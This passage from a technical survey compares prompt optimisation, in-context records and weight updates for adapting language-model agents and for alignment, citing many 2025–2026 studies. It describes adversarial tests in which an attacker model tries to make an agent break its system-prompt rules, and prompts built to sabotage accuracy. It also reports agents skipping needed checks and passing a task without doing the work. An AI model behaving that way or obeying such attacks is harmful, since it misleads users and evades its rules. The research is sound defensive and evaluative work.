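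The average score on four benchmarks was 48.8 with the original prompts, 54.9 when the program always edited the best candidate, and 61.3 when it used GEPA's rule for choosing which candidate to edit. GEPA's rule could keep a candidate with the instruction about attachments because it did well on oversized files, and a later edit could then add the missing condition.

### GEPA compared with GRPO

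Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on six benchmarks, using Qwen3 8B, a small open model. HotpotQA questions require facts from several documents, and HoVer requires finding the documents needed to check a claim. IFBench tests whether answers obey constraints, such as including a required word. In PUPA, a system gets help from an outside model while trying not to reveal private data. AIME-2025 and LiveBench-Math contain mathematics problems.

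GEPA changed only the prompts, while GRPO trained a low-rank adapter for 500 steps on each benchmark. Each step used 12 rollouts for each of four tasks, which comes to 24,000 rollouts per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Original system | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
| IFBench | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
| HoVer | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
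| PUPA | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 | 3,936 |

GEPA averaged 5.9 points higher than GRPO while using about a sixth of the rollouts. The paper's figure of up to 35 times fewer rollouts comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. GEPA used most of its rollouts to score candidate prompts on the validation set, and it had learned from only 79 to 737 rollouts by the time it reached its best result.

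GEPA also had more information per rollout. On HotpotQA and HoVer, its text feedback named the documents the system still had to find, while GRPO received only a score. GEPA's leads were largest on these two benchmarks, so part of its advantage may come from the feedback, not from editing text instead of weights. GRPO also gained only one point on HotpotQA after 24,000 rollouts, and better settings might have improved that result, although Agrawal and colleagues tried several. Training all the weights instead of an adapter left a similar gap on a simplified version of HoVer.

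GRPO gained 10.7 points on AIME-2025, while GEPA gained 4.7. A plausible reason is that written rules can improve search queries but can't easily supply the skill needed to solve competition problems. But the test had only 30 problems, each attempted five times, so the gap is nine answers out of 150.

GEPA also works on models whose weights are not available. On GPT-4.1 Mini, it raised the average over the same benchmarks from 53.0 to 65.2. Using the unchanged prompts that GEPA had developed for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average to 62.0, whereas an adapter trained for one model would not fit the other.

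A variant that merges modules from different candidates did slightly better on GPT-4.1 Mini, but on Qwen3 8B it lowered the IFBench score to 28.23, well below the original system's score. Choosing candidates by validation score evidently doesn't rule out a lower test score. The IFBench test used kinds of constraints absent from the training and validation tasks.

Short prompts are a disadvantage when an agent needs many specific facts. On AppWorld, Zhang and colleagues measured an average of 46.4% with GEPA's short prompts and 59.4% with ACE's playbook. The agent with the playbook read more than twice as many tokens per task, but caching, which lets a provider reuse earlier computations, greatly reduced the price of this extra input. Building the playbook took 39 million input tokens for a single pass over the training tasks, compared with 204 million for GEPA.

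### Comparing several attempts at the same task

One failed attempt doesn't show which of the agent's choices mattered. *TextualRL* (Huai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) borrows GRPO's idea of comparing several attempts at the same task, but uses the comparison to edit text. In each round, the frozen agent attempts each of up to 40 tasks four times. If a task has both successes and failures, a language model looks for the earliest visible difference between them and proposes at most one edit. If all four attempts had the same outcome, the model instead looks for a behaviour or an error that at least two tasks share.

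The model also writes evidence cards, which record what the agent did, under what condition and with what result. It writes them even for attempts that suggest no edit. A separate review then checks each proposed edit against the cards from all tasks. In the attachment example, a card from the tax-office task could show that an uncompressed PDF was accepted, and the review would restrict the rule to oversized files. The program applies two to four edits at a time and keeps the new text only if the success rate on a validation set goes up.

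The tests covered search questions, spreadsheets, office documents, document images, mathematics and ALFWorld. These are the average success rates in percent for two of the five acting models:

| Instructions | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 58.8 | 55.6 |
| Written by people | 73.7 | 56.1 |
| GEPA | 73.4 | 62.9 |
| SkillOpt | 82.3 | 67.8 |
| TextualRL | 83.2 | 71.0 |

On GPT-5.5, human-written guidance already produced more than half of TextualRL's gain. The same guidance hardly helped Qwen3.8-27B, which suggests that instructions need testing on the model that will use them. SkillOpt, an earlier method, also validates small sets of edits but analyses successes and failures separately. In three runs on Qwen3.8-27B, TextualRL averaged 70.7% and SkillOpt 67.4%, with standard deviations of about 0.3 points, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. TextualRL's 0.9-point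 lead on GPT-5.5 is less certain.

On Qwen3.8-27B, the average fell by 2.5 points with one attempt per task instead of four, and by 2.7 points without the review. Eight attempts added only 0.1 points. GPT-5.5 normally wrote the edits, but when Qwen3.8-27B wrote its own, the average was still 69.7%. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on edits from a stronger model.

Repeatedly selecting text on the same validation tasks can overfit the text to those tasks, even though no weights change. This happened on the office documents, where the validation score reached 62.5%, but the test score was 47.1% after the first pass through the training tasks and showed no lasting improvement after that.

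### Training the model that writes the instructions

In the methods above, the model that diagnoses failures is itself frozen. Shalev and colleagues trained it. Their system has an actor, which attempts the tasks, and a reflector, which reads the actor's attempts and writes its next instructions. Both started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and only the reflector's weights changed. If θ stands for the actor's weights and φ for the reflector's, the training problem is roughly

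max_φ E[R(π_θ(· | p))], where p ~ W_φ(· | p_old, τ), with θ fixed.

Here W_φ is the reflector, p_old the previous instructions, τ the recorded attempts and R the actor's average reward. For each set of attempts, the reflector writes eight versions of the instructions. The frozen actor repeats the same three or five tasks with each version, and GRPO updates the reflector from the resulting rewards. The reflector could be rewarded for advice that fits only those tasks, so its own prompt specifies that the instructions should help on future tasks.

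Shalev and colleagues tested the reflector on kinds of tasks that were absent from its training, so that it could not succeed by memorising good instructions. On ALFWorld tasks that involve cooling an object and putting it away, the actor succeeded 13.3% of the time with the initial instructions, 42.4% with instructions from an untrained reflector and 49.2% with those from a trained one. On tasks with two objects, the figures were 27.7%, 34.6% and 42.5%. Most of the gain on the cooling tasks was therefore available without training the reflector. All the reflector results are somewhat too high, because they use the best of ten successive prompts, chosen on the same tasks that measured success.

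The trained reflector also did better in seven of eight comparisons on MiniHack, a set of small grid games. The exception was the hardest task with three attempts per round, where the success rate fell from 18.8% to 14.1%. When Shalev and colleagues tested the MiniHack-trained reflectors on ALFWorld, the one trained with five attempts per round beat the untrained model on four of six kinds of tasks, while the one trained with three did worse on all six. Skill at writing instructions can therefore transfer to a very different environment, but not reliably.

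Zhu and colleagues describe MPO as a meta-planner, a model that gives an agent high-level guidance. They train it with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, which raises the probability of preferred outputs relative to rejected ones.

Both systems update the weights of another model instead of the actor's. The actor can be a model its user cannot train, but the system still needs a training run, which took about 20 hours on four processors for each reflector. The system's success on a new task also depends partly on what the writer learned in training, so a claim that such an agent adapts without fine-tuning is true only of the actor.

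### How many examples, and which ones

With a large context window, users can show a model hundreds or thousands of worked examples. *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (Upasani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on Llama models, using single questions rather than agent tasks. The main task was sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories. The accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model rose with more examples and levelled off at about 50 to 70 per category, or 3,850 to 5,390 in total. A 70-billion-parameter model needed fewer examples to do well, but its accuracy dropped at the largest number tested.

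The order of the examples changed accuracy by 2% to 3% over ten random shuffles. Choosing the examples most similar to the current message worked well for small prompts, and the best setting used only 77 such examples. In larger prompts, similar examples became repetitive, and random ones held up better. Requiring equal numbers of examples from each category did worse than drawing from the whole collection. Upasani and colleagues call these findings preliminary because most come from one benchmark.

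Worked solutions with written reasoning stopped helping much sooner. On difficult science questions, the larger model improved with up to four worked solutions, but with more, its performance levelled off and then got worse. Upasani and colleagues suggest that long solutions compete for the model's attention.

Irrelevant text can lower accuracy far more than bad ordering. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find instructions that lower the score without contradicting the task. Adding trivia about honey, the Nile and dolphins to a short prompt cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%. In most responses, the model copied the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of replacing it with an answer.

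How much examples help also depends on the task. They helped most on tasks whose answers have a fixed form, such as extracting facts from a document. On translation, more examples gave consistent but small gains. Upasani and colleagues attribute the small size of the gains to pretraining, where the models had already learned most of what the examples could show.

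## Context and weight updates compared on the same tasks

In some earlier comparisons, context updates and weight updates were not based on the same information. A comparison is fairer if both methods start from the same model and use the same tasks and feedback. Mirtaheri and colleagues ran such a comparison in November 2026.

### One model in four environments

The comparison used Qwen3.5-9B, an open language model with 9 billion parameters, on 109 tasks. In 22 of them, the agent had to fix a fault in xarray, a Python library. Another 21 involved managing files in AppWorld, and 22 involved measuring temperatures and melting points in ScienceWorld, a laboratory simulated in text. In the other 44, the agent had to correct a faulty query to a financial database. Tasks in the same environment share code, commands or data, so what the agent learns from one can help with the next.

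The agent worked through each environment's tasks one at a time, in five different random orders. It first made 16 attempts at each task with the same context and weights, and only these attempts counted towards its score. It then received the results with brief feedback, such as the number of tests passed. After adapting, it tried the same task again to collect more experience. Each score measures how much earlier tasks helped, because the agent had not yet adapted to the current one.

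Mirtaheri and colleagues tested three ways of adapting, alone and in combination:

- Context: the program placed full records of earlier attempts before the new task, up to 75,776 tokens. The best of four policies kept one successful attempt per task and stopped adding records once the space was full.
- GRPO: training updated a low-rank adapter after each round of 16 attempts.
- Self-distillation, with a method called SDPO: a slowly updated copy of the model reads the task together with another, successful attempt at it, or with the feedback if there is none. Training moves the agent's token probabilities towards the copy's, again through an adapter.

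These are the average success rates in percent, using the best context policy:

| Adaptation | xarray | AppWorld | ScienceWorld | Database | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| SDPO | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| GRPO | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Context | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Context and SDPO | 35.2 | 76.8 | 50.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
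| Context and GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

Context alone raised the mean by 20.6 points and GRPO alone by 8.2. Even the weakest context policy, at 43.5%, did better than GRPO. The benefit of combining the two is less certain. Adding GRPO raised the mean under all four context policies, but by only 2.2 points with the best one. More than half of that gain came from one of the five task orders, and in another the combination did slightly worse than context alone. Single runs in two further environments also showed gains, of 6.4 and 4.3 points.

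A few records provided much of the benefit. Under a policy that also admitted failed attempts, the context held records of only about three of the 21 earlier xarray tasks by the end, but success on xarray was still 35.6%, compared with 13.4% without adaptation. GRPO had made only 168 updates by the last xarray task, whereas the GRPO runs in the GEPA study lasted 500 training steps. On the database tasks, the longest sequence, GRPO alone did about as well as context alone, so weight updates might compare better in longer deployments.

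### Fewer lookups and fewer checks

With records of earlier attempts in its context, the agent did not have to rediscover the same things. It searched the xarray code less, almost stopped looking up AppWorld's documentation, and surveyed the simulated laboratory less often. Its attempts became shorter, including the successful ones.

But it also skipped checks that the current task needed. On the database tasks, it increasingly submitted a corrected query without running any query first. In one AppWorld task, the agent had to split a $119 electricity bill equally between the payer and three roommates. In one attempt with context alone, it found the bill and all three roommates, but requested $31.25 from each instead of $29.75 and submitted. The requested amount would be right for a $125 bill, so the agent may have copied it from the record of a similar task.

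With GRPO added, the agent calculated $29.75 in one attempt at the same task and read back all three requests before submitting. It succeeded in all 16 attempts, compared with 10 for context alone, and inspected the final state in seven attempts instead of one. Similarly, on other tasks, when the context policy was held fixed, the agent with GRPO still made few lookups but ran more database queries, repeated more tests after editing code, and checked its running experiments more often.

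Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that GRPO corrects habits that the context encourages but the reward doesn't favour. All 16 attempts in a round share the same context, so if those that include a check succeed more often, the update makes checking more probable. This is plausible but untested, because nobody forced or prevented the checks to see whether success changed. The rewards also don't always favour careful work. In a ScienceWorld task about the melting point of chocolate, the unadapted agent never heated the chocolate in one attempt but passed because it chose the right box at the end.

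The two kinds of adaptation also came to depend on each other. After one task order, Mirtaheri and colleagues removed either the records or the adapter from agents that had used both context and GRPO. On xarray, one such agent succeeded in 43.8% of attempts with both, 32.1% with the adapter alone and 23.6% with the records alone. On AppWorld, the adapter alone did worse than the original model. The agents had already practised these tasks, so the figures partly reflect memorisation.

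### A task on which weight updates won

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, June 2026) reported nearly the opposite result. The agent, Qwen3-8B, received a set of rules in its system prompt, whose instructions take priority over the user's. Another model played a hostile user and had three tries to make the agent break at least one rule, learning after each try whether it had succeeded. The agent went through 100 such scenarios, each with its own combination of rules.

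The weight-updating agents trained on these encounters while they were taking place. GRPO was unsuitable because it needs several attempts at the same task, and a deployed agent usually gets only one. Fallah and colleagues therefore used three methods that can learn from single attempts. The share of attacks that the agent resisted at the end was as follows:

| Adaptation | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|
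| None | 27.2% |
| Context | 24.1% |
| REINFORCE++ | 43.9% |
| PPO | 49.0% |
| SDPO | 75.2% |

Some of these scenarios had served as training data, but memorisation does not explain all of the improvement. SDPO also did better on scenarios the agent had not yet reached, averaging 61.2% compared with 28.3% for context.

The two studies differ in what carries over from one task to the next. A record can show where a function is located in xarray, and that fact is still useful in the next task. In the attack scenarios, the rules keep changing, but the habit of following every rule carries over, whatever the user writes. Old attacks demonstrate that habit only indirectly. The attacker also has an easier job, since it needs to find just one weakness while the agent has to obey all its rules at once.

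The context that *CLaaS* compared with weight updates was also weak. Its records contained the attacker's message, the outcome and the feedback, but not the agent's own replies, so they held no examples of a good defence. They were limited to 20,000 tokens, about a quarter of what Mirtaheri and colleagues allowed. *CLaaS* also did not test an optimised instruction, such as one GEPA might produce. The result therefore shows that weight updates beat this kind of record, but a better prompt might have narrowed the gap.

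SDPO came first in one study and last in the other, possibly because the feedback differed. After a failure in *CLaaS*, the copy of the model received feedback that the user's message was an attack and that the system instructions take absolute priority. This advice is right in every scenario, so training the agent to act as if it had received the advice also helps in later scenarios. In the study by Mirtaheri and colleagues, the copy often received a finished solution to the current task. A model that already has the answer has less need to look things up, and an agent trained to imitate it may learn to skip steps that the agent still needs. Mirtaheri and colleagues propose a similar hypothesis.

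The amount of training also differed. Fallah and colleagues kept each recorded encounter available for up to 50 SDPO updates, whereas Mirtaheri and colleagues used each round of attempts for only one. When Fallah and colleagues allowed only one update, SDPO's final result was 45.3% instead of 75.2%.

### Changing subjects, facts and markets

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, July 2026) compared eight methods on Qwen3-8B, including two that edit prompts (GEPA and ACE), supervised fine-tuning, a form of self-distillation called SDFT, and GRPO. Harrington and colleagues put each method through a series of training stages and, after every stage, tested it on all of them. Unlike the agents in the November study, most of these methods learned from prepared examples with correct answers.

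The first series moved from tool use to financial calculations and then to biology. GEPA gained almost 40 points on the financial questions, then lost nearly all of that gain after the biology stage because it rewrote the same prompt for the new subject. SDFT was the only method to finish at or above the original model's level on all three subjects. In SDFT, the model from the previous stage is the teacher, which limits how far each update can move the weights. Separate prompts for the three subjects would presumably have avoided GEPA's loss, but the agent would have had to know which prompt to use.

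The second series tested whether a model could learn facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026 without losing others. GEPA scored highest on changed facts, reaching 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Each test set had only 50 questions, so these differences could be due to chance. GEPA's search was also rewarded on a validation set of changed facts, which may have given it an advantage. Harrington and colleagues later removed edits that changed only wording or format, and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. After these changes, learning new facts no longer lowered scores on old ones, and GRPO scored about 0.22 on the last set of changed facts, compared with 0.17 for the original model.

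In the third series, the model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020 and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. The original model was right about half the time. SDFT raised accuracy on future years to about 62%, while GEPA, ACE and GRPO lowered it. Share prices depend on many things that aren't in a report, so a good analysis often gets no reward, and GRPO can easily reinforce a lucky guess.

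A final test used chains of actions in a simulated email program. A playbook written by ACE raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning on a stronger agent's successful runs raised an 8-billion-parameter model's rate from zero to 40.0%. The models and sources of experience differ, so these figures show that both methods can help but not which is better.

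Harrington and colleagues conclude that prompts alone are not enough in most of these settings. This is compatible with the November result. GEPA and ACE condense experience into general text, and in the first series the same text had to cover unrelated subjects. Mirtaheri and colleagues kept complete records of related tasks. These records are long, but they preserve details that an agent can reuse.

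All three studies relied mainly on models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tested much stronger agents, which kept their weights frozen and could store notes and skills between tasks. Each of its 120 tasks is a series of five work assignments in which later ones build on earlier ones. The best of 17 systems, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments, even with feedback and a second try after each failure. Some failures may come from assignments that were too hard. No system updated its weights, so the results don't show how much an update would have helped.

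### How each route generalises

An agent may succeed on tasks like those it has seen and still fail to draw simple conclusions from the same information. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) cites a well-known example from Berglund and colleagues (2023). Language models fine-tuned on statements of the form "A is B" often could not answer questions that required "B is A", but they had no such difficulty when the statement was in the context. A likely reason is that fine-tuning makes B more probable after A without making A more probable after B. When the statement is in the context, the network can use both parts, whichever one the question mentions.

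In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) used new datasets whose contents the models could not have known from pretraining. They gave models the same information either in context or by fine-tuning, then asked questions that required different kinds of generalisation. The fine-tuned models sometimes generalised surprisingly narrowly, and models given the information in context did better in some of these cases.

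Lampinen and colleagues' remedy uses the context to produce better training data. Suppose a company's documents state that every Model K pump uses seal 7, and that the pump in Building 2 is a Model K. A model with both sentences in its context can infer that this pump uses seal 7, and that seal 7 fits Model K pumps. The developer adds these inferences to the documents and fine-tunes the model on all of them, so it no longer has to derive the conclusions from its weights. They found that this improved generalisation on their own datasets and on other benchmarks.

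Fine-tuning has the advantage when the task is to learn a pattern from many examples. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, generated strings from artificial grammars, so no model could have seen the data before. They used the same strings for fine-tuning and as in-context examples, with no instructions in either case. Their test measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a valid string than to one made invalid by a single edit. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

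Fine-tuning on about 512 examples brought all 18 models above 0.99. With up to 32 examples in the context, averages for different model families ranged from 0.59 to 0.78. When both methods used the same number of examples, fine-tuning still did better for most models, although three came close with context alone. Learning from context worked worst when the strings consisted of tokens that were rare in the model's pretraining data, while fine-tuning was much less sensitive to the choice of tokens.

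The advantage disappeared when Ghosh and colleagues changed the grammar after learning. Both methods still recognised valid strings fairly well when one rule changed, but did about equally badly when more rules changed. However, on a set of ordinary English sentence pairs, fine-tuning generalised better to different data. The models were older, had at most 13 billion parameters, and had not been trained to follow instructions.

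These results are consistent if we distinguish drawing a conclusion from learning a pattern. A model can draw a conclusion from one or two sentences in its context, but it needs many examples to learn an unfamiliar grammar, and fine-tuning on those examples works better than putting them in the context. It is harder to predict which method will do better on a new kind of task.

### Fine-tuning on prompts that contain examples

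A developer can also train a model to use examples for one particular task. Bornschein and colleagues built each training sequence from several solved examples followed by a new one, and trained the model to predict all the answers. At test time, the fine-tuned model again received solved examples before the question. They compared this with the separate methods on 23 difficult reasoning tasks, using Gemma 2 models of three sizes:

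| Method | 2B, 30 examples | 9B, 30 examples | 27B, 30 examples | 2B, about 150 | 9B, about 150 | 27B, about 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context only | 37.2% | 57.1% | 64.6% | 37.6% | 56.6% | 64.2% |
| Fine-tuning only | 27.3% | 52.8% | 62.6% | 50.7% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Both | 55.3% | 68.7% | 72.3% | 67.5% | 78.7% | 81.8% |

With 30 examples, context did better than fine-tuning at every model size. With about 150, fine-tuning overtook it because the extra examples hardly helped the frozen models. Combining the two methods worked best throughout. With 30 examples, the combined method on the 9B model beat either method alone on the 27B model.

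The number of examples at which fine-tuning overtakes context depends on how the weights are trained. When Bornschein and colleagues used a low-rank adapter for the 9B model, fine-tuning on 30 examples gave 59.1% instead of 52.8%, slightly more than context. The prompts normally contained no instructions, so only the examples conveyed the task. Adding a short task description might have changed which method scored higher with 30 examples.

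On some tasks the difference was much larger. In one, the model reads a string of 20 zeros and ones and must say after each digit whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. With 300 examples in its context, the frozen 27B model solved about 2% of the strings. Fine-tuning solved all of them after about 100 examples, and the combined method after about 30. But in translation from Kurdish or Bemba into English, both kinds of fine-tuning did slightly worse than context alone. Bornschein and colleagues suspect that the model relied on translation skills from pretraining, and that training on so few sentences damaged those skills a little.

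### Training a prompt's effect into the weights

Context distillation trains a model to act without a prompt as it would act with it. In Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, the prompt can be an optimised instruction or a set of lessons from earlier attempts. The procedure needs a student, whose weights change, and a teacher, which can be the same model with the prompt in its context:

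1. The student receives a task x without the prompt and writes a response y.
2. The teacher receives the same task with the prompt c, and computes its own probabilities for each next token of the student's response.
3. Training changes the student's weights so that its probabilities move towards the teacher's.

*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026), which uses this method, writes the loss as

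L(θ) = E[(1/|y|) Σ_t KL(π_θ(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π_teacher(· | c, x, y_<t))],

where |y| is the length of the response and y_<t is the part before token t. Only the teacher's side contains c.

Take the office agent from the previous section, with the instruction to compress an attachment only if the server rejects it. With the instruction, the teacher sends the original file with probability 0.9 and compresses it with probability 0.1. Without it, the student chooses each with probability 0.5, and the loss for this decision is

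0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51.

If training raises the student's probability of sending the original to 0.8, the loss falls to about 0.04. The student then shows most of the instruction's effect on this decision without having the instruction in its prompt.

The student writes the responses itself so that it trains on the situations its own errors create. It will have to continue from such situations later, and it would rarely see them if it trained only on the teacher's responses. Ye and colleagues report that this method was more accurate than the others they tested on mathematics, text games and specialised tasks. A small student could also learn from a larger teacher.

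SDPO applies the same idea to single attempts, prompting the teacher with a solution or feedback. Its mixed results show the main risk, that the student can also learn the teacher's bad habits. If a prompt makes the teacher skip checks, distillation will probably make the student skip them too.

Matching the teacher's outputs may also miss some of what happens inside the network. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025) found in *IA2* that a model with examples in its context and a model fine-tuned on the same examples had clearly different internal activations, even when their answers were similar. They therefore added a training step before ordinary fine-tuning. This step records the model's activations with examples in its context, then trains the weights until the model has similar activations without them.

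On one sentiment task with four labelled examples, accuracy was 65.2% with fine-tuning alone, 85.4% with the examples in the context and 90.4% with the two training steps. The two training steps also brought the model's probabilities closer to how often it was right. However, this method was less accurate than context on true-or-false questions that require several steps of reasoning, at 62.4% compared with 66.0%.

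### When training becomes cheaper

Ghosh and colleagues point out that fine-tuning is costly during training, and context each time the model runs. If both give the same results, training becomes cheaper after

number of calls = training cost ÷ extra context cost per call.

Here is an illustrative example with assumed prices. Harrington and colleagues needed at most one hour on eight H100 processors for each training stage. At $3 per processor-hour, that is $24. Suppose the alternative is a context of 75,776 tokens, the full allowance in the November study, at $0.10 per million input tokens. Each call then costs an extra $0.0076, and training pays off after

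24 ÷ 0.0076 ≈ 3,200 calls.

An agent calls the model at every step, so 3,200 calls may be only 80 attempts of 40 steps each. If caching cuts the price of the context to a tenth, the break-even point rises to about 32,000 calls, or 800 attempts. With a 2,000-token context at full price, it would be 120,000 calls.

The training cost should also include the attempts that supply the data. GRPO used 32 attempts per task in the November study, but the context method learned from the same number. A context that shortens the agent's attempts offsets some of its own cost, which happened in all four environments. If the task changes every 1,000 calls and each change requires another $24 of retraining, the long context in the first example stays cheaper indefinitely.

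These experiments rarely produce equal results, so a developer usually has to compare the cost per successful task. If a model call costs $0.01 and an attempt takes 20 calls, a success costs an average of $0.40 at a 50% success rate and $0.50 at a 40% success rate. The agent with the higher success rate is therefore cheaper per success if its calls cost less than 25% more.

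## Prompts and training as ways to change an agent's conduct

An agent can complete its task and still do something its developer never intended, such as lying to a customer to close a sale. Developers try to prevent this mainly through alignment training, which updates a model's weights to give it the intended values and conduct. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, defines alignment in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) as whether a model reliably acts as intended, "including respecting the limits it has been given". A developer can also write such limits into a prompt, which is much cheaper than training and easier to revise, but may not work as well.

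*A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes functional alignment, which means doing tasks accurately and reliably, from normative alignment, which concerns ethics, safety and the user's preferences. Most of the best-known evidence for prompts is about functional alignment.

### A fixed prompt for untuned models

A language model that has only been pretrained makes a poor assistant. When a user asks it a question, it may repeat the question or invent more questions. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) made such base models behave like assistants with URIAL, a method that puts the same 1,011 tokens before every request.

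The URIAL prompt begins with general rules adapted from those of Llama-2-chat. They describe the format of the conversation, call for helpful, polite, honest and harmless answers, and allow the assistant to refuse. Three worked examples follow: a question about renewable energy, a role-play as a detective, and a request for the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The answers address the question in a friendly tone, list the main points where appropriate, and end with a short summary. In the third example, the assistant comforts the user, explains the ethical problem and suggests something constructive.

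Lin and colleagues compared URIAL with trained versions of the same models on 1,000 requests, 200 of which tested safety. Language models from OpenAI graded the responses from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Each cell gives the average grade first and the safety grade second:

| Model | Plain prompt | URIAL | Trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 2.90 / 1.57 | 4.33 / 4.29 | 4.47 / 5.00 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 / 4.92 | 4.44 / 4.75 |
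| Llama-2 70B | 3.33 / 1.50 | 4.74 / 4.96 | 4.67 / 5.00 |

On average, the prompt matched or beat training for the two stronger models, and it produced most of the improvement in safety. Ordinary worked examples did not have this effect, leaving Llama-2 7B with a safety grade of 1.97. The example about torture can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-2 70B still got 4.88 for safety when the prompt contained only the rules and the renewable-energy example. For that model, the rules or the tone of a single harmless answer must have been enough.

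In 2023, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a model on only 1,000 examples, with good results. They proposed that a model acquires its knowledge and skills in pretraining, and that alignment training mainly teaches it which style and format to use. To test this "superficial alignment hypothesis", Lin and colleagues took responses written by aligned models and measured how probable each token was under the base model, given the same preceding text. In one pair of models, 77.7% of the tokens were also the base model's most probable token, and 92.2% were among its top three. The exceptions were mostly stylistic words, such as "However", and words used in refusals and safety warnings.

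However, counting tokens is a weak way to measure a change in conduct. Suppose a trained model refuses a dangerous request in 100 tokens, and the base model assigns a low probability to only the first three, "I cannot help". After those three, the base model would continue the refusal in much the same way. Only 3% of the tokens differ, but the user gets a refusal instead of dangerous instructions. Likewise, an agent may take a hundred actions, and only one of them determines whether anyone is harmed.

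### Where the fixed prompt fell short

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) replied with *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, which tested URIAL on more models. They used MT-Bench, a benchmark that grades a model's answers to questions and follow-up questions from 1 to 10. URIAL came close to the trained version for two of the models Lin and colleagues had used. Llama-2 70B scored 7.11 with URIAL and 7.20 after training, and Mistral 7B scored 6.67 and 6.85. URIAL was far behind on more capable models. Llama-3 70B scored 6.40 with URIAL and 8.74 after training, and GPT-4 scored 6.50 and 8.99.

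Most of the gap came from the follow-up question. With URIAL, Llama-3 70B's score fell from 7.71 on the first question to 5.09 on the second, while the trained version's fell only from 8.96 to 8.51. URIAL's examples all end after one answer, so the prompt contains no example of a longer conversation. When Zhao and colleagues added a follow-up to each example, Llama-3.1 8B's score on the second question rose from 5.31 to 6.44, compared with 7.73 for the trained version.

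Part of URIAL's apparent success also came from the decoding settings. Lin and colleagues had the models always choose the most probable token and penalised repetition. With these settings, a later version of Mistral 7B scored 6.61 without any prompt, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. The trained model did well under almost any settings.

Scores on the first question levelled off after 10 to 30 examples in the prompt. With up to 50 examples, fine-tuning Mistral 7B worked about as well as putting the same examples in its prompt. Llama-3.1 8B had to be fine-tuned on at least 2,000 examples to match its best result with examples in the prompt. But fine-tuned models did better on the follow-up question, even though both methods used only single exchanges as examples.

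Removing the written rules from URIAL's prompt made no clear difference to these scores. This does not contradict the high safety grades above, because MT-Bench measures helpfulness, and Zhao and colleagues leave safety for future work. Neither study tested an agent that acts over many steps, and Lin and colleagues write that interactive agents may still need training.

### Training a model to rewrite the prompt

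URIAL uses the same prompt for every request. Trivedi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Align-Pro*, trained a small language model, the prompter, to rewrite each request before a larger frozen model answers it. If x is the request, x′ a rewritten version and y the response, the two models together respond with probability

π̃(y | x) = Σ ρ(x′ | x) π_F(y | x′), summed over all x′,

where ρ is the prompter and π_F the frozen model. Training changes only the prompter, and its objective is

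max_ρ E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(ρ(· | x) ‖ ρ_0(· | x)).

Here r is a reward learned from people's preferences between responses, ρ_0 is the prompter before this training, and λ sets how strongly the objective penalizes departures from ρ_0. The reward is computed by judging the response against the original request, so substituting an easier question does not increase the prompter's reward.

This problem has an exact solution:

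ρ*(x′ | x) ∝ ρ_0(x′ | x) · exp(R(x, x′)/λ),

where R(x, x′) is the average reward of the frozen model's responses to x′. Suppose the untrained prompter chooses equally often between two rewrites, whose average rewards are 0.8 and 0.4. With λ = 0.2, training multiplies the odds in favour of the better one by e², or about 7.4, so the prompter chooses it 88% of the time.

The first formula also shows a limit of the method. The combined response probabilities are a weighted average of what the frozen model would do with each rewrite. If the frozen model gives a harmful response at least 10% of the time however the prompter words the request, no prompter can bring the rate below 10%. Fine-tuning has no such floor. Its ideal result is

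π*(y | x) ∝ π_F(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β),

where β plays the same role as λ. If the harmful response starts at 10% and its reward is 1 lower than that of all the others, then with β = 0.2 its probability falls to about 0.07%. Real training may not reach this ideal.

Trivedi and colleagues proved an upper bound on how much reward the prompter loses compared with ideal fine-tuning:

r_max · E[TV(π*, π_F)] + r_max · E[TV(π_F(· | x), π_F(· | x′))] − λ · E[KL(ρ* ‖ ρ_0)].

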